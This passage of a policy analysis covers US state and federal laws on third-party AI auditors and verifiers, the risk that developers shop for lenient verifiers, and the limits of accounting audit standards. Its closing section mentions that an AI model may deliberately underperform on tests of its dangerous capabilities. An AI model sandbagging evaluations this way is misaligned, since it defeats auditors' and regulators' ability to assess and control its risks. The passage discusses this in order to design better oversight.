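The final bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, along with a companion bill, AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) explains that SB 813 creates the framework for verifiers, while AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity.

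The register must open by January 1, 2029, Xinhua reports. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with California law. The audit criteria therefore come largely from other state laws. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks, so an auditor checking compliance with it may again be applying thresholds the developer set.

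OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate system for California while national and international standards were still developing. That concern is reasonable for a company that sells in fifty states, but ISO/IEC standards take years to develop and let each company set its own thresholds, so waiting for them would not necessarily have given California better criteria.

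Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

The Illinois law does not define a good audit. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* says auditors still need to strengthen for AI. The commentary suggests the state's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance. It also urges other states to define an adequate safety framework, because auditing a weak one is of little use.

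Other states have been more cautious:

- **Connecticut:** The legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot programme. Private verifiers would assess products against safety standards set by the state, according to Fathom.
- **Virginia:** A law signed in April 2026 only tells a legislative commission to study the idea, as Fathom (2026) reports in a statement welcoming it.
- **Ohio:** HB 628 would have the attorney general license verifiers with help from an advisory council, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628*. It would also give developers of verified systems some protection from lawsuits. The last action that BillTrack50 records is the bill's referral to a committee in February 2026.

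In Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both use private verifiers, but neither has become law.

### Shopping for the easiest verifier

The main objection to licensed verifiers is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Manheim and colleagues list competition that drives standards down to the minimum among the common failings of modern industries, and Brundage and colleagues warn that flexible standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

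Suppose one verifier requires safeguards to block at least 99% of dangerous requests and another requires only 95%. A developer whose safeguards block 97% will hire the second. If other developers do the same, the strict verifier will have to lower its threshold or go out of business, even if both verifiers are honest and have excellent staff.

Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the state would set the target, so verifiers could compete only on the quality and price of their checks. In the example, neither verifier could offer a pass at 95%. But a lenient verifier could still fill its test with crude requests that almost any safeguard would block. To prevent this, the state would also have to control the mix of requests, and so would write much of the test it had hoped to leave to the market.

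Setting targets for real-world results would avoid this problem where harm is common enough to count. A state could compare how often certified customer-service agents issue wrong refunds, for example, but catastrophes are too rare to compare this way. If developers approved by a strict verifier had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those approved by a lenient one had a 3% chance, then after five years the strict verifier would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 86% chance. The state would probably see two clean records and have no reason to prefer either verifier.

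The other reply is that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Ohio's bill would allow the state to revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence or failed to reduce risks effectively, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. The threat could be powerful, because a verifier that loses its licence loses its business. But if the state discovers that a verifier was lenient only after a disaster, revoking the licence comes too late to help the victims.

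The state could find faulty audits sooner by checking the verifiers' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the first verifier reported that a safeguard blocked 99% of requests and the second found 90% under the same rules, the regulator would have a reason to investigate before anyone was hurt. Research on PCAOB inspections suggests that auditors work more carefully when an outsider may examine their files.

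A regulator would find it harder to revoke a licence if there were only two or three verifiers, since developers might then have nobody qualified to examine them. The market could easily be that small because there are so few frontier developers to hire verifiers. A regulator might therefore prefer smaller penalties, or assign verifiers to developers so that strict verifiers would not lose clients. Assignment would remove the developer's choice of verifier, which is the source of the race to the bottom, but it would also remove much of the competition that regulatory markets rely on.

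### Whether only the criteria are missing

Brown, whose firm sells AI audits, would argue that much of this work on auditing standards is unnecessary because accountants already have ISAE 3000, and that only the audit criteria need to be written by someone new. The proposals give this argument some support, since AEF-1 and the AALs deal mainly with auditors' access, independence and confidence, which accountants have worked on for decades. Brundage and colleagues base the AALs partly on accountants' limited and reasonable assurance. An Illinois auditor could probably follow ISAE 3000 in 2028 without waiting for a new board, but would still need someone to say what an adequate safety framework contains.

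Brown's argument is weaker where AI creates problems that accountants have not faced. An AI model may deliberately perform badly in a test of its dangerous abilities, whereas a company's bank balance does not change when an auditor checks it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to investigate such underperformance by examining the model's internal workings. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to get enough evidence, but does not explain how to get it from a model that may be deliberately underperforming. Accountants would need help from AI researchers to write that part of the standard.
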